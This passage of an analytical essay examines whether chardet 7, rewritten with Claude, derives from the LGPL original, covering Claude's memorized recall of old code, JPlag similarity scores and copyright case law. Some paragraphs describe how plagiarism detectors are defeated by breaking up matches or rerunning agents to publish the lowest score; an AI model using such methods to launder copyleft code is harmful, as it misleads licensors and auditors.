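In one error, Claude gave the names `ME_ONE`, `ME_TWO` and `ME_THREE` to the positions that the old state machine records when it is partway through a character. chardet stores these positions as plain numbers, and the names do not exist in its code. They look plausible beside the real name `ITS_ME`, which marks a successful match. Reciting the source code would not have produced them, so Claude seems to have understood what the states did and made up names for them. Blanchard concluded that Claude had far more than a superficial knowledge of chardet but could not reliably reproduce its source code.

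A second test suggests that he underestimated its memory. yannleretaille (2026) published a conversation, *2026-03-12 Opus 4.6*, in which the same model had no tools or web access. The user asked what it knew about chardet and how the library worked, then requested the full code of the `MultiByteCharSetProber` class. Claude produced about fifty lines of Python, including an LGPL notice that named Netscape and Pilgrim. It said it had reproduced the class from its training data and that there might be small differences.

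The differences are indeed small. The methods in Claude's version come in the same order and do the same things as in chardet's published class, mostly with the same variable names. An error message for programmers is also worded identically. Claude left out type annotations and a few checks, used a slightly different loop, and set up a two-byte buffer differently. Some of these differences may come from mixing releases, since chardet also published a version of the class without type annotations. Claude also got the license notice wrong, listing Blanchard as a contributor and omitting the company Proofpoint.

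The class comes from `mbcharsetprober.py`, one of the files Blanchard listed as code that Claude never saw during the rewrite. Two weeks later, Claude could write out most of that file from memory. The list is still correct about what was in Claude's context, but it doesn't show that Claude couldn't reproduce those files.

The test covers only one class in one conversation, and the user asked for that class by name, whereas Blanchard had told Claude not to use LGPL code. Before the user asked for the full class, Claude had also explained the library with a noticeably different, less exact version of the same code.

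Claude's recall also varied between sessions. In Blanchard's test, it failed to name two probers for Korean encodings that it named correctly for yannleretaille. During the rewrite, a subagent had to look up the name `MINIMUM_THRESHOLD`, and Claude then noted that the name was not `MINIMUM_CONFIDENCE`. In yannleretaille's conversation, Claude supplied the right name and its value, 0.20, without help. A single failure to recall something is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't contain it.

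Zoë Kooyman, the executive director of the Free Software Foundation, objected on these grounds, arguing that there is nothing clean about a model that has already taken in the code it is supposed to reimplement. Her point weakens one of Blanchard's reasons for using Claude, which was to keep his own memories of the old program out of the new code. Few maintainers could write out a fifty-line class almost word for word without looking at it, so Claude may have been more likely than Blanchard to reproduce the old code's exact wording.

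Blanchard reads the research on memorization as showing that telling a model to avoid certain code makes it less likely to reproduce that code but cannot rule this out. Such an instruction would probably have stopped Claude from producing a class it recognized as chardet's. It would have been less likely to stop Claude from reproducing a familiar routine in a new setting, because a model cannot look up where in its training it learned something.

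He also quotes Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition. Perens compares AI to a blender that mixes so much human knowledge that nobody can recognize any one source in the result. Anyone familiar with chardet would recognize `MultiByteCharSetProber` at once, so the comparison does not fit there, though it may still fit version 7, which has no probers and relies on Python's decoders to check whether bytes are legal. Tahri says this technique came from charset-normalizer, so where Claude did not follow chardet, it may have been following another detector it knew.

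## Do the similarity measurements show that no old code was reused?

Claude could recite at least part of the old chardet from memory, so version 7 might contain old code even from files Claude never opened. Blanchard searched for old code with JPlag, a similar program called Copydetect, and git blame. The results make it very unlikely that version 7 contains long passages copied from earlier releases. But the tools can miss smaller borrowings, and they provide little evidence about whether Claude reused the old design.

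### How JPlag compares programs

Universities use JPlag to catch students who copy programming homework. JPlag first converts each program into a sequence of tokens (Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, 2002, *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*). Each token records what kind of thing a piece of code does and leaves out names, comments and layout. The Java lines `int count = 0;` and `int total = 5;` both become "variable definition, assignment", so a student can't hide copying from JPlag just by renaming variables.

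JPlag then looks for the longest run of tokens that occurs in both programs. It marks that run so that it can't count twice, and searches the remaining tokens for the next longest. It ignores runs below a minimum length, because short runs turn up by chance in unrelated programs. The default minimum for Python is 12 tokens (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026, *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*). Users can lower it, but this may produce more false matches, according to JPlag's project page.

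JPlag reports two figures. The maximum similarity is the share of the shorter program's tokens that the matches cover. For the average similarity, Prechelt and colleagues give this formula:

average similarity = 2 × matched tokens ÷ (tokens in program A + tokens in program B)

Suppose one program has 100 tokens, another has 900, and 50 tokens match. The maximum similarity is 50%, because the matches cover half of the shorter program, but the average similarity is 10%. JPlag's *Match ranking*, an older help page, recommends the maximum for programs of very different sizes. A cheat can create such a difference by padding a copied program with code that does nothing.

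The help page also defines the average differently, as the mean of the two programs' shares. In the example, that would be about 28% instead of 10%, so a reader needs to know which formula produced an "average similarity".

### Blanchard's JPlag results

Blanchard compared each release with the next, from 1.0 to 7.0.0, and also compared the first with the last. These are some of his results:

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
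|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0.1 | 97.63% | 98.45% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% |
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

Before version 7, the average similarity was above 80% for 15 of the 17 pairs of neighboring releases. The 1.30% is negligibly higher than the 1.29% in his first reply to Pilgrim. Meeker says the result covers any prior release, but this later table compares version 7 only with 6.0.0 and 1.0.

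JPlag found three matches between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, of 18, 15 and 14 tokens, or 47 in total. If those 47 tokens are 1.30% of the shorter program, version 7.0.0 has about 3,600 tokens. With an average of 0.04%, the formula gives about 235,000 tokens for both programs together, so version 6.0.0 has roughly 231,000. The estimate for 6.0.0 could be off by more than a tenth because Blanchard rounded the average to two decimal places.

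JPlag found a single match of 15 tokens in the comparison with version 1.0. Applying the same arithmetic to that match gives about 2,300 tokens for version 1.0 and 3,700 for version 7. The version 7 figure agrees well with the earlier estimate.

Blanchard's averages fit only the 2002 formula. The help page defines the average as the mean of two shares, which can't be less than half the larger share. That definition would have given at least 0.65% for the comparison between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, but Blanchard reported 0.04%.

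The average similarity of 0.04%, which Kladaric cites in his account of the dispute, is nearly worthless as evidence. Version 6.0.0 has about 64 times as many tokens as version 7 because it includes generated language models. Even if Claude had copied all of version 7 from version 6.0.0, token for token, the average would have been only about 3%.

Blanchard's own table contains a case much like this. Version 6.0.0 has an average similarity of 3.30% with version 5.2.0, although 80% of the older program's tokens match. He explains that the new material pulled the average down while the detection code carried over unchanged, and he calls version 6.0.0 "Still a derivative, still LGPL".

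The maximum of 1.30% is much better evidence, because the size of version 6 does not dilute it. Blanchard also published all three matches in full, so readers can judge them for themselves:

- 18 tokens: two blocks of import statements, which load entirely different things.
- 15 tokens: the code that sets up the command-line tool, using Python's standard `argparse` module.
- 14 tokens: a list of two-letter language codes in version 7, which JPlag matched with a series of lines in version 6 that set variables to false.

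The third is plainly a false match, and code like the other two appears in many Python projects. None of these passages suggests that Claude copied anything.

Code can be reused and still get a low similarity score, as the drop between 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 shows. Version 3.0.0 was a reorganization of the same program by people who were not trying to escape its license, and nobody disputes that it stayed under the LGPL. Yet its maximum similarity with the previous release was only 44%. Blanchard mentions new naming conventions, but JPlag ignores most names, so structural changes probably account for much of the drop.

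### What Copydetect and git blame found

Copydetect uses the same method as MOSS, Stanford University's plagiarism detector. It selects fingerprints from short stretches of code and compares them file by file. It found no match between version 1.0 and version 7 above its threshold of 25 tokens.

The measured similarity between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 averaged 3.30%. The maximum was 59%, for `__main__.py`, a three-line file that starts the command-line tool and looks much the same in any Python package. `languages.py` was next at 25%, followed by `universaldetector.py` and `utf1632prober.py` at about 10% each. By contrast, many of the detection files matched at or near 100% between older releases.

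Claude had read both `languages.py` and `universaldetector.py` during the rewrite. Blanchard attributes the 25% to encoding names and a common Python pattern for defining data. Part of the overlap in `universaldetector.py` is the API, which he kept on purpose, but he describes two other overlaps between that file and version 7's `detector.py` as more substantive.

One is a way of recognizing UTF-16 and UTF-32 by counting null bytes (bytes with the value zero). In UTF-16 the letter A consists of the bytes 00 and 41, in either order, so English text has a null byte next to almost every letter. Blanchard is probably right that many programmers would think of counting them without seeing chardet.

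The other is the equivalence map, the table of replacement encoding names that subagents had read in the old file. JPlag's three matches include neither overlap, so it missed the piece of version 7 that Claude most probably took from the old code. The map is small and its contents are factual, so this only slightly weakens Blanchard's overall case, but it shows that 1.30% is not an upper limit on what Claude reused.

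Blanchard ran git blame with its most thorough search for copied code, which looks for lines moved or copied from other files. It attributed no line of version 7 to Pilgrim. But renaming a variable can be enough to hide where a line came from, so git blame is a good test only for verbatim copying.

Blanchard calls these "three independent measures". They are separate programs, but they all compare sequences of text or tokens, and they can all miss an old idea expressed in different code. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three different kinds of measurement would be.

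If Claude had reproduced old code from memory in version 7 as closely as it recited the class for yannleretaille, JPlag would almost certainly have found a match much longer than 18 tokens.

### Can a derived program score this low?

Corbet gave the counterexample of using a language model to translate chardet into Lisp, a programming language that looks nothing like Python. The similarity would be low, but most people would agree that the new code was derived from the original. Pilgrim had translated Mozilla's detector from C++ to Python, and JPlag would not have helped connect the two versions, because it compares programs written in the same language.

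Versions 6 and 7 are both in Python, so the parallel isn't exact. Corbet also relayed a point closer to this case, that people can ask a language model to rewrite a program in a different style, and a similarity checker will then treat the result as new.

*Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (Sağlam and Schmid, 2025) explains that people defeat detectors like JPlag by breaking long matches into pieces shorter than the minimum match length, which the detectors ignore. In an attack it describes, a program inserted useless statements into copied homework until JPlag rated the copy as less similar to its source than unrelated students' solutions were to each other. Nobody has accused Blanchard of disguising code in this way, but restructuring a program for good reasons also breaks up matches.

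JPlag's designers chose tokens meant to capture a program's structure, which is harder to change than its surface. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026), however, describes the tool as mainly capturing lexical and surface-level similarities. In the designers' own tests, JPlag reliably detected more than 90% of 77 plagiarized programs. But the volunteers who disguised programs for those tests mostly spent between 7 and 40 minutes on short student exercises, and a coding agent can restructure thousands of lines in that time.

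Moumoula and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, tested how such agents affect the similarity score. Prompted by the chardet dispute, they gave agents the full source code of six copyleft Python projects and asked for rewrites. A person pasted in fixed prompts but never edited the code. The agents then repaired their programs using tests that compared the programs' behavior with that of the originals. The researchers used JPlag 6.3.0, the same version Blanchard used, and reported the mean of the two programs' matching shares.

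In a first round on a single project, similarity varied widely with the wording of the request. The median was 64% when the agents had to keep the original file layout and 22% when they had to redesign the program from the ground up.

The researchers then collected 54 ground-up rewrites across all six projects. The median similarity was 12.6%, six rewrites scored below 5%, and the lowest scored 1.8%, although every agent had the original in its working folder. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 rewrites scored no higher than that against their own originals. Moumoula and colleagues conclude that chardet's 1.29% could come from either an independent program or a rewrite made with the original at hand.

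That conclusion is sound, but their data favor Blanchard a little more than it suggests. His maximum of 1.30% is lower than the mean score of each of their 69 rewrites, including the 15 from the first round. Their method of calculation would give chardet a mean of only about 0.66%. A score that low would be surprising if Claude had reworked the old program file by file.

Comparing chardet with these projects is still risky. Five of the six are applications that mostly call other people's machine-learning libraries, and the researchers warn that projects whose value lies in their own algorithms, as chardet's does, may behave differently. They also didn't test agents that had only a specification to work from. Claude's situation was somewhere between that and the situations they tested, because it started in an empty repository but read some of the old files along the way.

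The scores also varied greatly when the researchers repeated the same task. Three Claude rewrites of a project called Algo scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Someone who wanted a low score could therefore run an agent several times and publish the lowest. With three attempts, every combination of project and agent produced at least one score below 25%. Blanchard describes only one rewrite, and he has published the transcripts of its sessions, so readers can look for discarded attempts.

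Kladaric objects that when a detector finds no matching tokens, "It means the laundering was effective." By laundering he means feeding copyleft code to a model and presenting the output as free of its license. The experiment shows that this process can produce a low score. That doesn't make a low score evidence of laundering, because programs with no common origin score low too. If high and low scores both proved copying, no score could count in Blanchard's favor. Elsewhere in his article, Kladaric concedes that the JPlag numbers suggest structural independence.

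### Comparing the designs

A Lisp translation of chardet would keep the old program's probers, tables and rules for choosing a winner. A token comparison would miss them, but a programmer who compared the two designs would notice quickly. Blanchard's best reply to Corbet's example is therefore his comparison of the designs, which he published alongside the scores:

| Task | Versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | Version 7.0.0 |
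|---|---|---|
| Overall method | Many probers examine the same bytes, and the most confident one wins | Up to twelve steps run in order, each giving an answer or shortening the list of candidates |
| Checking whether bytes are legal in Chinese, Japanese and Korean encodings | State machines that follow the text one byte at a time | Python's own decoders |
| Scoring encodings that use one byte per character | Pairs of characters, sorted into four classes of likelihood | Pairs of raw bytes, compared with a statistical profile |
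| Separating similar encodings | A fixed table and three Hebrew probers, plus seven extra rules in 6.0.0 | Prepared lists of the bytes that distinguish two encodings, and a vote based on types of character |
| Python code without generated models | About 8,700 and 10,600 lines | About 4,000 lines |

The old probers stored state as they processed text. For the bytes C4 E3, the GB2312 prober's state machine moved from its starting position to "partway through a character" on the first byte and to "complete character" on the second. Each prober also updated its confidence as more text arrived. Version 7 uses Python to decode the text as GB2312 and rules out that encoding if decoding fails. The functions that do this store no state between steps.

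The statistics are different too. For a Russian text, an old prober ranked each letter by how common it was in the language, then used a 64 × 64 table to put each pair of neighboring letters into one of four classes, from "negative" to "positive".

Version 7 counts pairs of bytes without first turning them into letters. It gives more weight to pairs that help to tell the candidates apart, and compares the result with a stored profile of 256 × 256 possible pairs. The comparison uses a standard formula called cosine similarity. If t is the weighted count of a pair in the text and m is its weight in the profile, then:

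score = sum of (t × m) ÷ (√(sum of t²) × √(sum of m²))

The score is 1 when the text and the profile contain the pairs in the same proportions, and 0 when they have no pairs in common. The old code used a different calculation, and renaming or rearranging that code would not produce this one.

Blanchard wrote this comparison himself, but parts of it are easy to check. For example, the release notes for chardet 6.0.0 list fixes to several state machines, which confirms that the old method was still in use one release before the rewrite.

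A critic could make the two programs sound alike by describing them more generally. Both check for a byte order mark, rule out encodings in which the bytes would be invalid, and use letter or byte statistics to choose among the rest. Copyright can protect a program's structure as well as its wording, so Blanchard had to explain why he was free to keep this outline.

Blanchard pointed to three other detectors that use the same basic techniques. Henri Sivonen wrote chardetng for Firefox in Rust, without reusing code from Mozilla's old detector. Google developed the Compact Encoding Detector, which keeps a ranked list of candidate encodings and discards them more strictly as it reads. IBM's detector, part of the ICU library, has its own code but draws on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet. Blanchard argues that programmers keep arriving at these techniques because of the nature of the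 problem.

This is a good argument about the outline, although the three examples are not equally strong. IBM's detector shares an intellectual source with chardet, and Sivonen worked at Mozilla, so neither shows what someone who didn't know the old detector would invent. Similar programs also can't show where Claude got any particular detail. But Blanchard only needs to show that the outline comes from the problem rather than from Mozilla or Pilgrim, and the examples support that.

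Moumoula and colleagues found something similar in their own projects. One of them wrote a new version of each program from a description of what it should do. On average, these controls contained about 50% of the original's distinctive details, such as library names and constants, and the agents' rewrites contained about 45%. Face-swapping programs, for instance, tend to call the same few libraries. Shared facts such as chardet's equivalence map are therefore poor evidence of copying by themselves. The controls were an imperfect test because there was only one per project and the researcher who wrote them had already read the originals.

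### The lack of an outside comparison

Nobody outside the project appears to have published a rerun of Blanchard's JPlag test or a line-by-line comparison of versions 6 and 7. A rerun would be easy, since both versions and JPlag are freely available. Moumoula and colleagues took no position on the dispute and did not run their tests on chardet.

A more useful study would leave out the generated language models and compare version 7 with every earlier release. It would also include an independently written Python detector as a baseline, which Blanchard's tables lack, to show how similar two such programs normally are. Someone would then have to trace the thresholds, tables and special cases in version 7 by hand, because those are small enough for JPlag to miss.

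Even a careful comparison of the code might not reveal what an agent had read. In the Luxembourg experiment, neither the similarity scores nor the shared details showed that the agents had the originals. The researchers advise auditors to rely more on prompts, logs and the contents of the working folder. Blanchard's transcripts are a record of this kind for chardet.

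## Does a rewrite have to be a clean room to escape the LGPL?

United States copyright law doesn't require a clean room. The LGPL applies to a new program only if that program is a derivative work. Courts decide this by comparing the two programs for similarities in material that copyright protects, not by asking whether the programmer had read the old code. Without a clean room, Blanchard can't argue that copying was impossible, but Pilgrim, or another owner of the old code, would still have to identify what Blanchard or Claude took from it.

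### What exposure proves

Someone who sues for copyright infringement must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected parts of the work. Defendants rarely admit to copying, so courts let the owner prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works resemble each other in ways coincidence would not easily explain.

In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, separated two questions that lawyers often confuse. The first is whether the defendant copied anything at all. Similarities in facts or stock phrases count as evidence of copying, because they can show where the defendant got the material. The second is whether the defendant took enough protected expression to infringe the copyright. Facts and stock phrases don't count toward the second question,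 because anyone may use them.

Pilgrim's argument about "ample exposure" is relevant only to whether copying took place, and he has a good case that it did. Blanchard had known the old code for over a decade, Claude could reproduce some of it from memory, and, according to Blanchard's own log, subagents extracted a table from an old file. A court could accept all of this and still find that copyright did not protect any of the copied material.

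The Led Zeppelin case ended in much the same way. Skidmore, who represented the songwriter Randy Wolfe's trust, claimed that "Stairway to Heaven" copied Wolfe's "Taurus". The guitarist Jimmy Page testified that he owned the album with "Taurus" on it, though he denied knowing the song. The jury found that Page and the singer Robert Plant had access to "Taurus" before they wrote "Stairway to Heaven". But it also found that the songs' original elements were not similar, so Led Zeppelin won.

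On appeal, Skidmore argued that the trial judge should have told the jury about the inverse ratio rule, under which strong evidence of access lowers the amount of similarity a copyright owner has to prove. The rule is the nearest thing American law has had to Pilgrim's argument. The Ninth Circuit introduced it in 1977 and applied it inconsistently. In its 2020 decision on Skidmore's appeal, the court abolished the rule within its circuit, writing that it "defies logic". Four other appeals courts had already rejected it, and only the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, still endorsed it. The law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman reports that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

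Pilgrim might therefore have a slightly better case in Ohio than in California. But even the 1977 decision required some similarity between the works, however strong the evidence of access.

### How Altai replaced a copied program

The most useful precedent for chardet is *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992), which also concerns a program that a company rewrote after someone there had worked from the original. Judge Walker wrote the opinion for the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York.

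Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests into the form each operating system required. In 1984 a programmer named Arney left for a competitor, Altai, and took copies of ADAPTER's source code with him, in breach of his contract. He used them to write a similar component, OSCAR. About 30% of OSCAR's code came from ADAPTER, and nobody else at Altai knew about the copying.

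Altai learned of the copying in 1988, when Computer Associates sued. Its president, Williams, asked Arney which sections he had copied, but never looked at ADAPTER himself. He locked away Arney's copy and kept Arney out of the rewrite. He then gave eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR a description of the operating system services involved. They kept what they lawfully could of the old OSCAR and rewrote the rest in about six months. Altai sold the result, OSCAR 3.5, to new customers and sent it to existing ones as a free upgrade.

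The trial judge awarded Computer Associates $364,444 for version 3.4, and Altai dropped its appeal against that award. He found that version 3.5 did not infringe, and the Second Circuit agreed.

Some of the details help Blanchard considerably. The trial judge and the appeals court both assumed, for the sake of argument, that Altai had access to ADAPTER's code while writing version 3.5, so Altai's precautions did not decide the copyright question. The judges cleared version 3.5 based on a comparison with ADAPTER. Altai had also kept the name OSCAR and offered the new code as an upgrade, much as Blanchard did with chardet, and neither court took this as a sign that the code was derivative.

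But Altai kept the man who knew the original away from the rewrite, whereas Blanchard wrote the requirements for version 7, reviewed the code and pointed Claude to some of the old files. A judge may also be more willing to assume access for the sake of argument when the company has been careful. A court that learned subagents had read `universaldetector.py` in full might examine the new code with more suspicion.

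Computer Associates also accused Altai of misusing trade secrets, and the Second Circuit sent that claim back to the trial court. Trade secret law can protect ideas that copyright does not, but it would not help Pilgrim, because he published chardet's source code.

### Abstraction, filtration, comparison

Walker's opinion is best known for its method of comparing programs. In 1986 another appeals court had treated a program's overall purpose as its only idea, and everything not necessary to that purpose as protected expression. The program in that case managed a dental laboratory, so its idea was simply "the efficient management of a dental laboratory". By the same reasoning, chardet's idea would be guessing an encoding, and copyright might protect nearly every choice about how to do it. Walker thought this much too broad, because each part of a program can have an idea of its own. He set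 out three steps instead:

1. **Abstraction.** The court describes the older program at several levels, from single instructions up to its overall function. For a Chinese prober in the old chardet, the bottom level would be the lines that look up a byte in a table. Above that come the state machine, the prober that combines it with character frequencies, and the group that picks the most confident prober.
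2. **Filtration.** At each level, the court removes whatever copyright doesn't protect. This includes ideas, public-domain material, and choices that efficiency or outside factors dictate, such as compatibility with other programs or common programming practice.
3. **Comparison.** The court checks whether the newer program copied any of what remains, and how important that part was to the older program.

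Hardly anything of ADAPTER remained after this process. The trial judge found almost no identical lines in version 3.5. Most of the similar parameter lists (the information that modules pass to each other) were in the public domain or necessary for the program to function, and the few others contributed too little to matter. The operating system determined which services both programs requested. The two programs had a similar overall organization, but the judge gave this no weight because it was so simple and obvious.

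No court has applied these steps to chardet. The published comparisons suggest the following answers:

| Level | In the old chardet | Does copyright protect it? | In version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Probers, state machines and the code that coordinates them | Mostly yes | Three short JPlag matches, none of them distinctive |
| API | Names, parameters and default values | Probably not, because other programs depend on them | Kept on purpose |
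| Tables of facts | Replacement names for encodings, character substitutions | Probably not | Some identical entries |
| Arrangement of modules | Groups of probers, each with its own state and confidence score | Possibly | Absent |
| General outline | Look for a byte order mark, rule out encodings, score the rest | No | Much the same |

The matching lines are easy to dismiss. In an article on applying the test, Greenspun argues that courts should filter out a call to a standard library if the library offers no other way to do the same thing. That description fits most of the `argparse` code that JPlag matched.

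The table of replacement encoding names is a little harder to judge, because Claude probably took some entries from the old file. Copyright doesn't protect facts, but it can protect a creative selection of them. An owner could argue that the twelve entries are such a selection, but the table follows a public standard for browsers, which left little room for creativity in choosing them.

The arrangement of probers is the part of the old design that copyright is most likely to protect. Other detectors do the same job without it, so neither efficiency nor the problem itself dictates it. But version 7 doesn't use it, so Blanchard's comparison of the designs would help him more in court than his similarity scores.

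Percentages matter little in this test. Walker wanted courts to filter the older program rather than the newer one, partly so that they would not overlook a small borrowing that was vital to the original. Twenty copied lines could infringe if they were central to the old detector, while a much larger overlap might not infringe if it consisted of facts about encodings.

Judges can also disagree about where an idea ends. Walker admitted that the limits of protection for program structure "are not completely clear". Version 7 shares an outline with the old chardet, but a court would probably call that outline an idea, since other detectors follow it too. In Altai's case, the trial judge appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT, to examine the programs. No independent expert has published a comparable report on chardet.

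Pilgrim would also have trouble suing over the design himself. Under the Copyright Act, the copyright in a derivative work covers only what its author added, as Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old* explains. His port kept Mozilla's structure, so his copyright covers mainly his Python code. The comparisons showed almost nothing like that code in version 7. The arrangement of probers came from Netscape, so a claim about it would belong to whoever now owns Netscape's copyright.

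### What a clean room is for

Clean rooms became well known in the 1980s, when IBM's competitors wanted to sell computers compatible with the IBM PC. They needed their own version of its BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine. IBM had published the BIOS source code in a technical manual, so it could easily claim that a competitor's programmers had read it. Phoenix Technologies used a clean room and emphasized that its programmer had never worked with Intel processors.

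The clean-room method works because people can't copy, even unconsciously, what they have never seen. If the new program still resembles the old one, it's probably because both had to do the same job. According to Digital Law Online, a lawyer usually also checks that the first team's description contains no protected expression from the original. Blanchard mentions no such check of his requirements or design document.

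A clean room is therefore evidence that a program is independent, but the law does not require one. In his defense, Blanchard quotes antirez, the programmer who created the database Redis, who calls a clean room "just an optimization in case of litigation". The Build, a blog about the database PostgreSQL, argues instead that the wall between the teams "does the legal work". That is true for defendants who rely on the wall to deny having had access to the original code, but the judges in Altai's case ignored the wall and the company still won.

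antirez also points to the history of free software. Developers of the GNU project rewrote the Unix tools, and he thinks many of them had probably seen Unix source code. Linus Torvalds knew the source code of Minix, a small Unix-like system under a restrictive license, when he wrote Linux. Minix's author criticized the design of Linux but did not accuse Torvalds of infringement. These examples are good evidence of what programmers have long considered fair. They are weaker evidence of the law, because an owner who doesn't sue hasn't necessarily agreed that the new program is lawful. antirez also describes copyright more narrowly than Walker did, as covering mainly code that someone has pasted, translated mechanically or disguised.

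Blanchard overstates the precedents when he writes that clean-room programs with far more overlap "have been upheld", citing the copies of IBM's BIOS. No court ruled on the BIOS that Phoenix or Compaq wrote. IBM took action against several less careful manufacturers, and those disputes ended in settlements.

NEC's dispute with Intel is a better precedent, because NEC's programmer had seen the original. Intel accused NEC of copying the microcode, the instructions inside a chip that carry out its commands, of its 8086 and 8088 processors. The programmer had studied Intel's microcode before writing NEC's, so NEC could not claim to have used a clean room. It set one up for the trial. An engineer who had seen neither company's microcode received the appropriate hardware and wrote a third version. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that NEC found this version very similar to Intel's, while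 Intel saw significant differences.

Judge William Gray concluded that the need for compatibility explained the similarities in certain routines, and in 1989 he ruled that NEC had not infringed. NEC had used its clean room to test which similarities the task itself produces. Blanchard or his critics could run a similar test by asking programmers who have never read chardet to write a detector from his requirements.

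Tech Monitor inferred from the ruling that manufacturers would probably have to show that their engineers had no access to the original code. NEC won even though it could not have met that standard. The ruling is a limited precedent, however, because it came from a single trial judge. Gray also held that Intel had forfeited its copyright by allowing chips to be sold without a copyright notice, and Intel would have lost on that ground alone.

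### Three more cases that Blanchard cites

*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) concerned a program that let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. Connectix's engineers repeatedly copied Sony's BIOS to work out how it behaved, but the finished product contained none of Sony's code. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Blanchard writes that the court did so because the final product contained no infringing material, but the judges also relied on the fact that Connectix had no other way to reach the unprotected ideas in Sony's BIOS.

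Chardet's source code is public and the LGPL lets anyone read and copy it, so Blanchard doesn't need this exception to excuse what Claude read. The case still helps him against Pilgrim, because it shows that a program can be lawful even if its developers worked directly with the original. But it can't show that version 7 contains nothing protected, the point Pilgrim's side disputes.

Blanchard cites *Google v. Oracle* (2021) as a fallback, in case something protected survived the rewrite. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java declarations, which name functions and specify how to call them, so that Java programmers could easily write for Android. It wrote its own code to implement those functions. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright protected the declarations, and ruled that copying them was fair use.

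Google v. Oracle gives good support to Blanchard's reuse of chardet's API, which is tiny compared with the part of the Java API that Google copied. It would help him much less if someone found old detection code in version 7, because the Court treated declarations as further from the core of copyright than the code that implements them. The Court also gave weight to Google's use of the declarations in a new setting, smartphones. This argument would be weaker for Blanchard because version 7 replaces the old chardet for the same users and the same purpose.

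In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a derivative work has to incorporate protected material from the original. Rimini serviced Oracle's software and had written files that worked only with that software, which the trial judge had considered enough to make them derivative works. Congress had explained the law similarly in a 1976 report, quoted by Digital Law Online, which says the new work must "incorporate a portion of the copyrighted work in some form".

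This answers one of The Build's main objections, that version 7 is a drop-in replacement with the same functions and behavior. Copyright does not protect behavior, and compatibility alone doesn't make a program derivative. But "in some form" can include structure as well as text, so Blanchard's program still has to be compared with the earlier one.

### The strongest case for Pilgrim

A lawyer for the old code's owners would probably rely on copyright's protection of structure, which is a better argument than claiming that exposure to the code settles the matter. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that copyright could not be limited to the exact text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". Walker quoted him and applied the principle to software. A low JPlag score would not defeat this argument if version 7 had kept the old program's distinctive organization.

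Blanchard's good intentions would not be a defense either, because people can infringe copyright without knowing it. George Harrison lost a lawsuit because "My Sweet Lord" copied "He's So Fine", a song he had heard years earlier. Digital Law Online cites the case as a warning to programmers who have read the source code of a program similar to the one they are writing. The warning applies to Blanchard, and even more to Claude, given what Claude could recite from memory. The lawyer could add that everyone involved in writing version 7 already knew the original.

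The lawyer could also compare the rewrite to a translation, which replaces every word of a novel and is still a derivative work. Lee Hollaar's 2002 treatise, Digital Law Online, applies this to programs rewritten piece by piece. The first new section, combined with the remaining old ones, makes an infringing version, the next section makes another, and so on until none of the old text is left. Hollaar thought that only "some extraordinary act, such as a clean room implementation" could break this chain of infringing versions. Pilgrim argued something very close to this about chardet, and the treatise is the best legal authority for his position.

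Hollaar acknowledged that there was no case law on the point, and his argument fits version 7 only loosely. Claude started from an empty repository, so new code didn't gradually replace old code over a series of versions. A translated novel also keeps its scenes, characters and order of events, whereas version 7 dropped the probers and the way they competed. Harrison lost because the two songs sounded alike. The rule on unconscious copying makes people liable even if they don't realize they have copied, but the owner still has to prove the same degree of similarity.

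The owners' best chance is therefore to find a small oddity in version 7, such as a mistake carried over from the old chardet or a special case that serves no purpose in the new design. In *E.F. Johnson v. Uniden*, a 1985 case about two-way radios, the defendant's program contained the same errors and the same unnecessary instructions as the plaintiff's. The court considered the unnecessary instructions strong proof of copying, since no practical need could explain them. A similar find in chardet would prove copying, but the owners would still have to show that the copied part was protected and important enough to matter.

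### What licensing experts concluded

Fontana, the LGPL co-author, first gave his opinion on a mailing list for Fedora, a Linux distribution. Beasley (2026), who maintains Fedora's chardet package, had asked there on 5 March how to handle the new license. Two weeks later Fontana replied that he had looked at the matter "a bit more closely" and was not persuaded that version 7.0.0 was a copy or derivative work of the LGPL versions. He did find it questionable to put the MIT license on code that AI had written.

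Fontana was cautious in his later GitHub comment too. In the version Willison quotes, he begins with abbreviations meaning that he isn't Blanchard's lawyer and isn't giving legal advice. He also limits his conclusion to what he can "currently" see, so he could change his mind without contradicting himself if someone found protected material from the old versions.

Meeker, who thinks Fontana is probably right, points out that nobody can completely insulate developers from public code, so every attempt to reimplement open-source software raises the question of whether they had seen the original. She also suggests that AI can help by acting as "a neutral actor" between the person who writes the specification and the one who writes the code. Claude's neutrality is doubtful in chardet's case, because it had learned the old code in training.

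In a comment that Kladaric quotes, Bruce Perens did not recommend rejecting an AI-written program "with verified low-similarity to other works" because of legal risk "at this time". He was not happy about this, and wrote that "the wrong side may have won". He reasoned that copyright law deals mainly with literal copying, which he thought AI avoids. This oversimplifies American law, because courts have protected the structure of programs for decades. His advice may still be sound for version 7, whose structure is new, but it would be risky for a program that reworded the old code but kept its design.

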